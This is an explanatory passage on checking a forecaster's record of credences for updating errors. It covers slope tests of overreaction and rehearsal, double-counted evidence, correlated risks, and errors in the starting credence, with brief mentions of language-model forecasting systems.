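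An analyst with forecasts on many questions can calculate the slope. A positive slope suggests rehearsal, or reading new evidence in line with old beliefs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies this score and the test of movement to AI agents, interprets a negative slope as overreaction. Double-counted reports should also produce a negative slope. In the informant example, counting the copy moves, on average, an analyst who starts at 10% up to 17% and one who starts at 90% down to 83%.

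If the slope is positive, she can try a safeguard from the forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). In one version, a language model estimates how likely each new piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. It receives a summary of the earlier evidence but not the current probability, so it can't count that probability as further evidence. The analyst could likewise show a colleague her list of entries with the total hidden, then ask him to judge the new report.

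### What a clean history can hide

An analyst could pass most of these tests by never changing her credence. Augenblick and Rabin note that a person who ignores some signals looks the same as one who never received them. Their test also can't detect an error in a change that starts from exactly 50%, because $2p-1$ is then zero. An analyst who knows others will check her history may be tempted to smooth it, which would make it useless for finding mistakes.

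Pooling a forecaster's estimates for several risks adds less information than it seems to, because the same crisis may change her credences in nuclear war, engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI on the same day. Treating those changes as three independent observations would be correlation neglect.

The tests also miss an error that she made before her first entry. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 histories, the test flagged these people 6% of the time, barely above the 5% expected for people who made no mistake. A simpler test, of whether credences drifted in one direction on average, flagged them 52% of the time. This worked only because evidence kept arriving until they were nearly certain of the answer, which rarely happens when people estimate the probability of catastrophe.

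Suppose the analyst counted the memo three times in reaching her first recorded credence, 57%, and has since responded correctly to every piece of news. Her history of credences may look normal. She can still find the mistake if her record lists what went into the 57%. When she removes the memo and its copies, her odds will fall by a factor of 64 instead of the factor of 4 she intended.
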